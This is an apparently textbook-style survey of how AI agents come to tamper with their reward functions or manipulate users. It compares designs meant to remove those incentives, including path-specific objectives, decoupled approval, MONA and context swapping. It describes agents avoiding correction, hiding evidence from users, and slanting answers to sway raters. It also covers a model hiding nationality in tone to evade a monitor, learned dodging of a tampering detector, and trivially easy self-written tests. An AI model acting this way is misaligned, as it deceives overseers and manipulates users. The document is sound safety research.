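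| Agent | Reward function it optimises | Behaviour in the gridworld | Remaining reason to influence the reward function or feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Whichever one is in place at each step | Sets both parameters to +1, gathers rocks and diamonds | To raise its reward |
| Current function, planning for changes | The present one | Avoids the user, gathers rocks | To keep the present function |
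| Current function, ignoring changes | The present one | Passes the user, gathers diamonds | None |
| Direct learning | The intended one, inferred from the user's data | Goes to the user at once, then gathers diamonds | To make the data more informative |
| Counterfactual | The one a safe policy would have led to | Gathers diamonds | To learn what that function would have been |

### Scoring the future with the current reward function

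Everitt and colleagues trace the second and third designs to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite their own code. At time k, the agent simulates possible futures and scores them all with its current reward function. This changes its objective from $\sum_t R(S_t; \Theta_t)$ to $\sum_t R(S_t; \Theta_k)$, which removes the arrows from later reward functions to the rewards it counts.

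The agent's later actions will still follow whatever reward function it has by then. It may push rocks into the goal area for a while, receive a correction, and have to take them out again. If it plans for such changes, there is a longer path, $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$. Keeping the present function ensures its later actions serve its present goal, so it avoids the user. An assistant with this incentive would discourage people from correcting it.

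If the agent ignores the changes, it plans as though it will choose every later action using its present function. This removes the arrow from $\Theta_2$ to $A_2$ in the diagram of its objective. The agent then has no reason to avoid the user or to seek correction. Because the user stands on its direct route, it gets corrected on the way. However, the agent optimises a hypothetical future, which may restrict how developers can train it, and it can't prepare for corrections that it could have foreseen.

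A developer may end up with either version without choosing it. Everitt and colleagues note that some forms of SARSA, an algorithm that learns from the action the agent takes next, may naturally plan for changes, while Q-learning, which learns from the best next action available, may ignore them. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, builds a related agent that chooses the best action in an altered model of the world, then performs it in the real world. People can improve the agent's reward function through an input terminal, and the altered model suppresses the agent's incentive to manipulate them as they do so.

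### Three assumptions about the reward function

The claims in the table rest on three assumptions, each of which appears in the diagrams as a set of missing arrows.

| Assumption | Meaning | Failure if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Private | The reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions | The agent may change it to convince others that it will cooperate |
| Uninformative | The reward function reveals nothing about how the world will develop | The agent may change it to see how the user reacts, and learn something useful |
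| State-based | The reward at each step depends on the state of the world, not on the reward function in place at that step | A function that pays for being left unchanged gives the agent a direct reason to protect it |

An agent that ignores changes needs only the first and third, because it assumes that its later actions won't use information from later reward functions. The first is plausible for a file on a company's server, but much less plausible when a person's preferences determine the reward, because people act on their preferences in ways that change the world.

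### Learning the intended reward without steering the lesson

An agent that ignores changes to its reward function is unprepared for them. An agent that treats its reward function as something to be learned can plan for corrections and even welcome them, as long as it can't steer what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) calls a learning process uninfluenceable if background facts about the environment fully determine what the agent learns. Without a restriction like this, the agent may accept a loss under every possible reward function to steer its learning in a convenient direction.

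Suppose an agent can reach one diamond and two rocks, and will adopt whichever goal the user names. The user would name diamonds, but pestering makes them name rocks. Pestering loses the agent half a point under either goal. The agent still pesters, because two rocks minus half a point score 1.5, while one diamond scores only 1. Gathering the same two rocks without pestering would score half a point more under either goal.

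Direct learning prevents this by making the reward depend on the user's real preferences, $\Theta_*$, and treating everything the user says or does as evidence about those preferences. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a person's goals from their behaviour, works this way. No arrow leads into $\Theta_*$, so the agent can't change the preferences that determine its reward. The three assumptions now apply to the user's data instead of the reward function. The agent may still gain by making those data more informative, which is usually welcome, though Everitt and colleagues point out that it could mean forcefully interrogating the user.

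The design depends heavily on the likelihood function, which gives the probability of each piece of data under each possible set of preferences. Nobody observes $\Theta_*$, so the agent can't learn this function from experience and designers have to specify it. A common choice assumes that people act roughly in line with their goals and make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. This assumption doesn't describe data the agent has tampered with. In the running example, an assistant whose likelihood function leaves out swaying would take an average rating of 7.8 as evidence that people really value slanted answers. A misspecified function can also lead the agent to dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

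The counterfactual design does not require designers to specify the likelihood. Instead, they choose a safe policy, and the agent optimises the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed that policy. In the gridworld, the safe policy is to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user updates rewards can predict that this would have produced a reward for diamonds, so it gathers diamonds whatever the real parameters are. The diagram is a twin network in which the reward depends on the actual state of the world and the hypothetical reward function. No arrow leads from the actual reward function to the reward.

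The prediction works only if the user responds to events in the same way in both worlds and the agent can learn how the user responds. The calculation can take a lot of computation. The agent may also ignore a real update that nobody would have made under the safe policy. As a safeguard, Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the designs so that the agent learns its reward function in one of these ways but ignores possible changes to the learning process. If the learning goes wrong, users can then replace the learning process with one that always returns the current reward function, and the agent has no reason to resist.

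### If the user's own preferences can change

The diagrams for all these agents treat the user's real preferences as fixed. To represent a user whose preferences the agent can influence, the diagram needs a separate node for the real preferences at each step, $\Theta_{*,t}$, with arrows into it from the previous action, state and preferences. The designs perform very differently when preferences can change in this way.

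An agent that evaluates the future with its current reward function, and plans for changes to that function, has a second way to protect it: influencing what the user wants, and therefore which corrections the user makes, through the path $A_1 \to \Theta_{*,2} \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$. For example, if the user is about to find out that rocks are worthless, the agent benefits from hiding the evidence.

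The agent that ignores changes has no such path, because neither later reward functions nor the preferences behind them enter its objective. This holds only while those preferences are private. A user whom the agent has persuaded to like rocks might push some into the goal area, which opens the path $A_1 \to \Theta_{*,2} \to S_3 \to R_3$. The frozen model of the user's original preferences has the same limitation. It removes the path through later opinions to the predicted clicks, but the agent can still benefit from influencing a user if the user's behaviour affects something else in its objective.

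Direct learning is affected most when the agent can change the user's preferences. It was protected only because no arrows led into those preferences, which feed directly into the reward. Once the agent can change them, it has the shortest possible path through them to the reward, $A_1 \to \Theta_{*,2} \to R_2$. With one diamond and two rocks in reach, the agent earns 1 point per step by serving a user who wants only diamonds, but 3 by serving one who has come to value rocks as well. Better inference doesn't help, because an agent that always knows exactly what the user wants still gains by making those wants easier to satisfy. Designers could cut the new path by defining the target as what the user wanted at the start, but they would then be deciding which of the user's preferences, past or present, should count.

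When the user's preferences can change, the counterfactual agent is still protected, because its actual actions can't affect what the user would have wanted under the safe policy. But predicting what the user would have wanted is much harder, because it requires a model of how their beliefs and preferences would have developed. Finding a safe policy is also harder. Standing beside the user is harmless if their preferences are fixed, but if those preferences can change, even the choice and wording of questions can affect the answers.

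### Asking about an action the agent didn't take

Another approach allows an agent to influence the people who judge it, but keeps this influence from favouring the action that caused it. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) have the agent draw two actions independently from its policy at every step. It performs one, a, and asks a supervisor about the other, k. The supervisor reports how much they approve of k, taking its long-term consequences into account, and training uses only this report to adjust the probability of k.

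Suppose the performed action distorts the report by an amount c, which is the same whichever action the agent asks about. If δ(s, k) is the true approval of k in state s and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, the average training update is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)]$$

The second term splits into two factors because the two actions are independent. The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions sum to one, which makes the average change in their logarithms zero. The distortion therefore has no effect on the average update. In the diagram, the design cuts the path from an action through the distorted report to that action's score.

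Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
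| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure rewards, for comparison | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent trained with decoupled approval tampered no more often than an agent with secure rewards, which disturbed the blocks only incidentally. The detector failed because the agent learned to avoid triggering it by moving each block a little at a time. However, the supervisor was a neural network that gave accurate approval at each of roughly 100 million steps. Human supervisors would be slower, and they may find it harder to judge an action whose results they never see.

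The assumption of equal distortion is the weak point with human raters. Uesato and colleagues say it fails for "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise the feedback specifically when the rater is asked about those same actions. A slanted answer is one such action, because the rater has to read it to judge it. Suppose a rater in the running example reads one answer, then reads and rates a second, and stays swayed if either one sways them. The slanted answer always earns 7.8 as the second answer. The plain one earns 6.4 if the assistant never slants its first answers, and 8.8 if it always does. Decoupling therefore reduces the slanting here but doesn't end it, because training settles where the two scores are equal, with the assistant slanting about 58 percent of its answers.

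### Looking only one step ahead

Most of the fall in tampering, from 78 to 18 percent, came before decoupling. Those agents optimised only the approval of their present action, so they used chances to tamper when they came across them but didn't go looking for any. *MONA*, by Farquhar and colleagues, builds a design around this kind of short-sighted training. Each action earns its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much it will help later:

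$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s_i, a_i) = r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

One design never passes later rewards back to earlier actions during training, so the influence diagram has no arrows from future states and rewards to the objective. The agent can still learn to act with the future in mind, but the foresight has to come from the overseer.

In one experiment, a language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on them from the rewritten text. The data were built so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised mentions of nationality. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to encode nationality in the tone of its summary, so it described an English applicant's finances more negatively than an identical Welsh applicant's. With the same rewards,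 MONA produced a model whose decisions didn't depend on nationality. In another experiment, a model wrote tests and then code to pass them. Ordinary training led to correct but trivially easy tests, while the model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but did better on a separate set of good tests.

The overseer has to judge whether a plan looks sensible without seeing how it turns out. When Farquhar and colleagues instead based approval on the decisions a frozen copy of the model then made, the hidden signals came back because the summariser learned to steer that copy.

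The agent still has an incentive to make the overseer overrate its plans, and Farquhar and colleagues say the design can't solve sycophancy in individual responses. The design also loses good strategies that no overseer would recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues considered it unnecessary for the systems of early 2025.

### Moving agents between groups, or starting again

A learning rule that optimizes only immediate reward can still be part of a larger training process that favors future reward. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrates this with population-based training, which trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In one test, an agent could give up half a point now to gain a full point at the next step. Short-sighted learners almost never did so when trained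 alone. They often did under population-based training, because learners that gave up the half point tended to score better and get copied.

Their remedy, context swapping, moves the learners between separate copies of the environment. With N learners and N groups of users, learner i serves group (i + t) mod N at time t. If a learner makes its users more generous, the next learner gets the benefit, which cuts the arrow from a learner's actions to the users it meets later. The method assumes that the groups do not influence one another, which is doubtful for people who share a social network. It worked well in the simple tests, although with ten learners and selection after every step the unwanted behaviour still appeared up to 20 percent of the time. It did not work well in a simulated recommender. Farquhar and colleagues explain in their paper on PSOs that each learner eventually returns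 to the users it changed, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it.

Developers can prevent a model's answers from affecting its own reward through the raters by training a fresh model after each round of feedback. People judge one model's answers, and their judgments train its successor, so the path runs from the first model's answers through the raters to the second model's reward. Anthropic retrained from scratch in each round when it developed an early assistant in 2022, though it did so to improve the preference data.

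This works only if no model is rewarded for its successors' scores, and if developers don't decide what to carry over between rounds by its long-run effect on ratings. Retraining is expensive, and it rules out methods in which a person and a system have to learn from each other during a task. It also doesn't remove the old model's influence from the data, since the new model still learns from people whom the old one swayed.

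### One objective with different baselines

Farquhar and colleagues argue that many of these designs are implicitly PSOs. Each protects some delicate state by scoring actions as if that state had a value the action couldn't affect, and the designs differ mainly in where that value comes from.

| Design | Protected state | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen preference model | The user's preferences | Fixed at their original value |
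| Current reward function | The reward function | Fixed at its present value |
| Counterfactual reward function | The reward function | What a safe policy would have produced |
| Decoupled approval | The process that generates feedback | A separate draw from the agent's own policy |
| Context swapping | The users | Other groups, which drift apart over time |

The comparison fits the current-function agent only if the agent ignores changes to that function. An agent that plans for them still has a path through its own later actions, whereas a PSO takes the later policy as given. Direct learning, which isn't in the table, has no baseline to use when the user's preferences start to change.

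On this view, the designs have the same weaknesses as their baselines. Decoupled approval uses the agent's own policy as its baseline, which can lock in manipulation, as in the earlier example of an assistant whose default was its own latest policy. The assumption of equal distortion rules that case out. A PSO also doesn't need the privacy assumption, because it blocks only the agent's influence on the protected state and lets that state affect the rest of the world.

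All of these designs, including the PSO, make an agent safe only if the protected state is stable. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the earlier proposals relied on this assumption without acknowledging it. The assumption may be reasonable for a reward function stored in a computer, which an agent is unlikely to rewrite by accident, but people can change in response to almost anything an assistant tells them.

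## Influence that remains after the incentive is removed

An assistant trained on a path-specific objective (PSO) gains nothing by swaying people, but it will still sway them if the answers that score best for other reasons are also persuasive. In the running example, raters took a point off the slanted answer, so the PSO led the assistant to answer plainly. Suppose instead that raters enjoy the slant and give it an extra point, whether or not it sways them. A plain answer earns 5 + 4H and a slanted one 6 + 4H.

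| Answer | Raters swayed | Ordinary rating | PSO, with the plain answer as default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10% | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Slanted | 70% | 8.8 | 6.4 |

The PSO removes the 2.4 points that the slanted answer gained through the rater, but the extra point remains, so the assistant still gives the slanted answer. It has no instrumental control incentive (ICI) on H, yet it sways seven in ten raters. Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the content that most interests a user, given their current view of the world, would also radicalise them.

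"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" compares the problem to the difference between safety and security in computing. If a programmer has to type a full command before deleting a project, accidents become unlikely, but an attacker can type the command too. A path-specific objective (PSO) deals only with deliberate influence, so it protects people whose beliefs are stable, meaning that influence not aimed at those beliefs is unlikely to harm them.

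### Drift in a simulated recommender

Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens without that stability. They used a simulated recommender built by Krueger and colleagues, as they had when comparing baselines. The simulation has 10 types of user and 10 types of article, and a table gives the probability that each type of user clicks on each type of article. At every step, the simulation draws some users at random, and a small neural network picks an article for each user and earns a point per click. A click makes that type of user more loyal, so the simulation draws that type more often. Whether or not they click, users become more interested in the type of article they saw.

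Twenty copies of this environment run for 2,000 steps. Each recommender learns from immediate clicks, which come before any change in preferences. Every ten steps, copies of the best recommenders replace the worst. This selection creates the incentive to change people, as in Krueger and colleagues' tests.

The three PSO variants, one for each baseline, therefore change only the score used for selection. Farquhar and colleagues ran the experiment with 100 random seeds and measured drift as the cosine distance between the starting and current tables, which depends on the pattern of preferences but not their overall size.

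All three variants reduced preference drift at comparable accuracy, but none eliminated it. Loyalty, which the designers had left unprotected, changed at about the same rate as before.

Context swapping, which moves recommenders between groups of users, at first reduced preference drift because the constant changes slowed learning. Later, the variety of users acted as a regulariser, keeping the networks from fitting one group too closely. Accuracy improved, and preferences then drifted more.

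Farquhar and colleagues also tried a policy that picked articles at random. It had no objective and did not learn, but it also caused some drift, because people see more of some topics than others by chance. If a user sees ten articles, each chosen by a coin toss between sport and politics, they will see exactly five of each only about a quarter of the time. Otherwise they see more of one topic, and their interest in it grows more.

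An accurate recommender causes faster drift because it keeps showing people the topics they already like. Removing the incentive doesn't stop this, and a recommender could avoid it only by matching users' tastes less closely. However, the simulated users never tire of a topic, so the instability is built into the simulation and isn't evidence about real people. The experiment also couldn't include a corrected score like the one in the barging experiment, because the designers didn't know how users' preferences ought to develop.

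### A proxy for the protected state

A learner can also get around the objective because of how it estimates the missing counterfactual. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) illustrates this with a mobile game whose matchmaking algorithm tries to increase spending. The algorithm can match a new player against a stronger opponent who has an expensive weapon. The new player loses, decides the weapon made the difference, and buys it.

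Designers who want to stop this could reward the algorithm for the purchases players would have made if they still ranked the weapons as they did before the match. Armstrong and Gorman first describe a case where this works. The player knows that a longsword and a much flashier, more expensive sword are equally good. Losing to either one teaches the player that swords are useful, but only losing to the flashy one makes them overrate it. Under the original ranking, the algorithm predicts that the player would buy the cheaper longsword after either match, so it no longer has a reason to choose the opponent with the flashy sword.

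In the second case, the expensive weapon is a mace, which players use differently from a sword. A player who loses to the mace comes to overrate it and starts learning to use it. The ranking and the skill change together, so the algorithm's data include no player with the new skill and the old ranking. The table shows two models that fit these data equally well, one predicting purchases from the ranking and the other from the skill.

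| Opponent's weapon | Player's skill | Player's ranking | In the data? | Ranking model predicts | Skill model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | swords | weapons equal | yes | longsword | longsword |
| Mace | maces | mace better | yes | mace | mace |
| Mace | maces | weapons equal | no | longsword | mace |

The objective depends on the last row. An algorithm that learned the ranking model has no incentive to prefer the opponent with the mace. One that learned the skill model predicts that the player will buy the mace anyway, so it chooses that opponent and inflates the player's ranking, as it would without the safeguard.

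A learned model may well mix the two predictions. Suppose the longsword costs 10 coins and the mace 30, and the model gives a quarter of the weight to skill. It predicts average spending of 15 coins after a match against the mace and 10 after one against the longsword. The safeguard has reduced the mace's advantage from 20 coins to 5, but the algorithm still chooses the mace. The correct calculation gives both matches the same score, so even a small weight on skill determines which one the algorithm chooses.

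Armstrong and Gorman expect the problem to be common, because players' skills after a manipulative match will tend to correlate with high spending, and restoring the old ranking will not usually remove that correlation. A few unusual players might supply the missing combination, but they could mislead the algorithm. For example, an artist might not notice how powerful the mace seemed and buy it for its looks. The algorithm would then base its treatment of every player on her case.

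The heavily slanted answer discussed earlier, which swayed everyone who read it, left a similar gap in the data. In the game, designers might fill the gap with an experiment in which they tell some players who have just lost to the mace that the two weapons are equally good, then see what those players buy. This would work only if the message corrected the ranking without affecting anything else that influences purchases.

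### What the replies concede

In a reply to Armstrong and Gorman, Everitt and colleagues agreed that an agent without a control incentive on a variable may still influence it as a side effect, especially when the variable is statistically related to utility. They maintained that the concept identifies an agent's instrumental goals, because controlling a variable can be a means to higher utility only if the diagram admits the incentive. They renamed the concept from "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive" to distinguish it from control as a side effect.

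Armstrong answered that the danger goes beyond side effects, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the variable. Everitt and colleagues accepted that there might be subtleties. The game doesn't contradict their theorem, because an algorithm that predicts purchases from skill alone is optimising a model in which rankings don't affect purchases, so it has no ICI on rankings. But if purchases really depend on rankings, the algorithm is optimising the wrong model, and it keeps changing rankings in the direction that raises spending. The theorem can't help designers who don't know which model their system has learned.

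Farquhar and colleagues treat the objection as a problem of stability. They accept that an agent might systematically influence a delicate state that carries information about utility, even without an incentive to do so. They suggest studying such cases as "incentivized side-effects" and leave this to future work.

Holtman, who had developed similar agents, defended the method in comments on the post. In his example, a site's agent suggests five posts in turn, and the user leaves after declining one. The user has a 50 percent chance of clicking on a post about cats and a 40 percent chance of clicking on one about pandas. Clicking on a panda post changes their opinion of pandas, and they then click on every later panda post. Five panda posts earn 2 clicks on average, while five cat posts earn about 0.97. If the agent ignores its effect on the user's opinions, it calculates an average of about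 0.66 clicks for the panda posts, so it suggests cats. The method prevents manipulation in this example because the panda posts' only advantage was that they changed the user's opinion.

Holtman also criticised the game's diagram for omitting other ways the choice of opponent affects purchases. For example, an opponent who stole all of a player's possessions would force the player to buy replacements. Designers could deal with the proxy by holding the player's knowledge fixed along with their rankings. But each additional variable they hold fixed makes the agent less able to raise purchases, and Holtman remarked that choosing opponents at random would be less cumbersome. If knowledge were held fixed, the agent would also get no credit for matches that teach people to play well.

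Holtman conceded that the agent can still influence people. If every available post changes opinions, opinions will change whichever one the agent chooses. He preferred to say that the method "suppresses" an incentive instead of removing it, because cutting one path may leave others open. He also doubted that designers could model an individual's original opinions accurately from that person's clicks alone. Pooling data from many users makes it hard to separate opinions held before the recommendations from those held after. Learning from one post per user would avoid this problem but leave much less data, and might lead to much worse recommendations.

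### Impact incentives

The ICI doesn't cover the assistant at the start of this section, because the assistant gains nothing by swaying people. Carey and colleagues introduced the impact incentive for such cases in *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2025), a later version of *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*. The concept covers an agent's influence on a variable whether that influence is useful to the agent or only a side effect.

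Carey's thesis, which has a chapter of the same title, defines the concept by comparing the agent with a baseline policy π′. The analyst chooses a function δ that measures the distance between two values of a variable W, and a threshold c above zero. There is an impact incentive on W if every optimal policy π satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\big(W^{\pi}(\varepsilon),\, W^{\pi'}(\varepsilon)\big)\big] > c$$

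for some setting ε of the background variables. $W^{\pi}(\varepsilon)$ is the value that W takes under the agent's policy, and $W^{\pi'}(\varepsilon)$ is the value it takes under the baseline in the same circumstances. The definition in the thesis limits W to variables that the decision can't affect, but this must be a slip, because no policy could have an impact on them.

In the example where raters enjoy the slant, the only optimal policy under the PSO is to slant. The plain answer is the baseline, and the distance is 1 if a rater's state differs between the two policies and 0 otherwise. Six raters in ten have a distance of 1, so the average is 0.6, which is an impact incentive at a threshold of 0.5, for example. The assistant trained on a frozen reward model also has an impact incentive on its readers without an ICI. Carey gives the example of a recommender showing persuasive videos that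 users would have clicked on even before the videos changed their preferences.

Under the graphical criterion, a diagram with one decision admits an impact incentive on W if and only if there are directed paths from the decision to both W and a utility node. These two paths can be separate, whereas an ICI requires a single path from the decision through W to a utility node. Under the PSO, one path leads from the answer to the rater's actual state and another from the answer to the score.

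Carey proves this by considering each path in turn. If the decision can't affect W, then W has the same value under every policy and the distance is always zero. If the decision can't affect any utility, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, whose distance from itself is zero. When both paths exist, Carey builds a model in which the decision is 0 or 1 and every variable along the two paths copies it. The agent maximises its utility only by choosing 1, which makes W 1, while W is 0 under a baseline that always chooses 0.

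Any variable that admits an ICI also admits an impact incentive, because a path through the variable to a utility node provides both of the required paths. But in a particular model, an agent can have an ICI without an impact incentive. In the earlier variant where being swayed added only one point, the assistant had an ICI on H but did best by answering plainly, so it had no impact compared with a baseline of answering plainly.

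The criterion rarely rules anything out for human feedback, because reading an answer can almost always affect a person and any useful objective depends on the answer. Designers therefore have to measure the impact, and the result depends on the baseline they choose. If the baseline is a policy that always slants its answers, an assistant that answers plainly has an impact on 60 percent of raters, because the slanted answers would have swayed them and the plain ones don't.

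Whether an influence is instrumental or a side effect can also depend on how the analyst draws the agent. Carey considers a system trained by Q-learning, which learns to predict each action's future reward and then picks the action with the highest prediction. If the analyst draws the whole system as an agent maximising reward, the diagram admits an ICI on the next state of the world. If the analyst draws only the part that picks the highest prediction, its effect on that state is a side effect. The system is physically the same in both diagrams, and Carey notes that its harmful influence could still be finely tuned to its objective.

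### Penalising changes in people

Designers who want to limit the impact itself can use an impact measure, the kind of penalty introduced earlier. If the agent maximises

$$U - \lambda\, \delta(w, w')$$

where w is the person's state, w′ is a baseline state and λ sets the size of the penalty, it will have the smallest possible impact for whatever expected utility it attains. In the example where raters enjoy the slant, a penalty of λ points for each rater whom slanting changes gives the slanted answer 8.8 − 0.6λ under the ordinary rating, against 5.4 for a plain answer. The assistant answers plainly only if λ is above about 5.7.

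Combining the penalty with a PSO lowers this figure. The slanted answer then scores 6.4 − 0.6λ, so a penalty of more than about 1.7 points per changed rater is enough. The PSO already removes the assistant's gain from swaying people, so the penalty only has to outweigh the extra point raters give because they enjoy the slant. But the penalty, like any impact penalty, also brings back an ICI on the rater's state.

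This incentive can lead an agent to stop people from developing new interests. Suppose an assistant loses one point for each user whose interests differ from those they started with, and three users in ten would take up a new hobby after talking to friends. The assistant could add a remark that discourages all three, but each user would lower its rating by 0.2 points. The remark would save an average of 0.3 points per user in penalties, so the assistant gains by making it. An assistant trained on a PSO that protects users' interests would lose the 0.2 points and save nothing.

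The penalty works better here if the designers compare users with how they would have developed under a safe policy. The baseline then includes the friends' influence, so the assistant would be penalized for discouraging the hobby. But any interest that begins with the assistant's answers still counts as a departure from the baseline. If a good explanation of the night sky led someone to take up astronomy, the assistant could reduce its penalty by dampening their enthusiasm.

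A PSO does not prevent what Ward and colleagues call degenerative feedback loops, such as echo chambers and filter bubbles. The agent observes what a user likes and shows them more of it, the user comes to like it more, and the agent adapts again. Each step can be the best response to the user's current preferences, without any attempt to change them. The loop only requires the agent to respond to users' tastes and affect them, and a PSO permits both. Ward and colleagues suggest combining PSOs with other methods to deal with these loops, but note that penalizing impact would bring back some of the bad incentives.

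Carey recommends PSOs when the worry is deliberate manipulation by the agent, and penalties when designers know how a state should behave and want to prevent any drift from it. For example, political content creators might be pushing a recommender's users towards extremism. A PSO would give the recommender no reason to intervene, but a penalty for drift would reward it for suppressing the creators' posts. However, the penalty would require designers to specify which political views users should hold or keep, which they can't easily do for a delicate state. A baseline that included the creators' influence would not help, because it would treat the resulting extremism as normal.

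A penalty can be easier to estimate than a PSO, which depends on a state that nobody can observe. Carey points out that a penalty can instead compare the distribution of states under the agent's policy with that under the baseline. In the running example, an experiment that gave some raters plain answers and others slanted ones would show that 10 percent of the first group and 70 percent of the second were swayed.

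Comparing distributions can miss changes that cancel out. Suppose another answer also swayed 10 percent of raters, but none of those swayed by the plain answer. The two distributions would be identical, so the penalty would be zero, even though a fifth of the raters would be in a different state than under the plain answer.

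## Checking the causal structure the analysis assumes

All the results so far assume that the arrows in the diagram match the true causal structure. An experiment that gives some raters plain answers and others slanted ones shows how many raters each answer sways and what ratings it earns. But it may not show whether being swayed changes the rating, and the assistant's incentives depend on that.

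### Two diagrams that fit the same data

In an appendix to *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues compare two diagrams that no one could distinguish using any record of the agent's behaviour. Carey gives the equations in his thesis. An agent chooses D, which is 0 or 1, and another variable, W, always copies it. In one diagram, W affects the agent's utility, which is W + D. In the other, W affects nothing and the utility is 2D.

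| | Utility = W + D | Utility = 2D |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent chooses 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Agent chooses 1, but W takes the value it would have had under 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Instrumental control incentive (ICI) on W | yes | no |

Both diagrams give the same probabilities under every policy. Randomising the agent's choice doesn't distinguish them, because W still follows the choice. Only an experiment that sets W separately can test the third row, where the diagrams differ. Everitt and colleagues add that W has positive value of control in the first diagram. The graph allows this, but with these equations the value is zero, as in the copying model described earlier.

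Reversing an arrow can matter as much as removing one. In a second example, Y and W always have the same value, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the utility is W + D. If Y causes W, an agent that could set Y to 1 would raise its best expected utility from 1.5 to 2. If W causes Y, setting Y would leave it at 1.5.

Decision analysts earlier used a weaker definition of a causal influence diagram, which requires everything the decision affects to be downstream of it. Both diagrams in each pair satisfy that definition. A diagram can therefore be good enough for choosing the best action and still show the wrong incentives.

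For the assistant, setting W separately would mean changing whether a rater is swayed without changing the answer they read. Researchers could try this by warning some raters about the slant beforehand. The comparison would be valid only if the warning affected ratings solely by preventing raters from being swayed, but it might also make them resent the answer.

### Errors that a result can survive

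The criterion for an instrumental control incentive (ICI) depends only on directed paths from the decision through a variable to a utility node. A diagram with mistakes can therefore still rule out an ICI correctly, as long as it includes every such path that exists in reality. The criterion for a response incentive is more sensitive to mistakes because it also excludes observations that add nothing to the others, and a mistake elsewhere in the diagram can make a useful observation look useless.

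| Error | Can the diagram still rule out an ICI? | Can it still rule out a response incentive? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing arrow | not reliably | not reliably |
| Superfluous arrow | yes | yes, unless the arrow is an information link |
| Unmeasured common cause | yes | not reliably |
| Two human nodes merged into one | yes | yes, if the agent observes both or neither |
| Structure that changes over time | yes, if the diagram has every arrow that ever exists | yes, if the agent's observations also stay the same |
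| Several decisions, with all but one drawn as chance nodes | yes | yes |

If a diagram leaves out an arrow that belongs there, the analysis can miss an incentive to influence readers. Suppose a company trains an assistant on a frozen reward model, and its diagram correctly shows no path from the answer through the current reader to the score. An engineer then adds a small bonus for answers that live readers copy and paste, but nobody updates the diagram. If swayed readers copy more, the assistant can now score higher by swaying them. The theorem doesn't apply, because its proof requires the path to be absent from the real process, not just the diagram.

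An unnecessary arrow causes at worst a false alarm. Any model that fits the true diagram also fits one with extra arrows, because a function can ignore one of its inputs. Suppose automatic tests alone determine a coding assistant's score, but its designers draw an arrow from the programmer's mood to the score. The graph then admits an ICI on mood, and the designers may waste time investigating it. Carey notes that nobody has established how often an incentive that a graph admits is actually present. Adding arrows to be safe also makes the diagram less informative, and one with an arrow between every pair of nodes rules out very little.

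Including an information link that the real system lacks is more dangerous. Suppose the diagram shows the assistant reading a profile that records each rater's susceptibility. The rater's writing style then seems useless because it adds nothing to the profile, so the diagram rules out a response incentive on writing style. If the software never loads the profile, the assistant may learn to infer susceptibility from writing style and tailor its answers to what it infers.

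An unmeasured common cause can make an arrow seem to exist when it doesn't. In the running example, swayed raters score each answer four points higher than unswayed raters do, which looks like clear evidence of an arrow from H to U. But suppose a rating depends only on the answer and the type of rater, as follows.

| Type of rater | Share | Rating of a plain answer | Rating of a slanted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
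| Swayed by either answer | 0.1 | 10 | 9 |
| Swayed only by the slanted answer | 0.6 | 6 | 9 |
| Swayed by neither | 0.3 | 6 | 5 |

The ratings match those in the original example, so the two models would produce identical records even if researchers could measure perfectly who had been swayed. In this version, though, being swayed does not affect anyone's rating. Preventing it would leave the slanted answer's average at 7.8, rather than lowering it to 5.4 as in the original model, so there is no ICI on H. A path-specific objective (PSO) based on the original model would take away points that the slanted answer earned in some other way.

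The theorem that rules out ICIs still holds when there are hidden common causes, because its proof works separately for every setting of the background variables, whether or not they are correlated. But hidden common causes can affect response incentives. Suppose an assistant sees only a rater's account number, which its designers believe is unrelated to anything else about the rater. If the company issued low numbers during an advertising campaign that attracted unusually susceptible people, the assistant could learn to slant its answers for raters with low numbers.

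Merging two human nodes keeps every path that ran through either of them, but it can create a path that neither had. With a frozen reward model, the assistant's answer affects the current reader, while past raters affect the score. If the designers combine the reader and the raters into one "human" node, a path runs from the answer through that node to the score, and the graph wrongly appears to admit an ICI. Merging can also create a cycle, which a causal influence diagram can't contain. For example, a rater's first impression may affect the follow-up question they ask, and the reply may affect their final opinion, so treating the first impression and the final opinion as one node creates a cycle.

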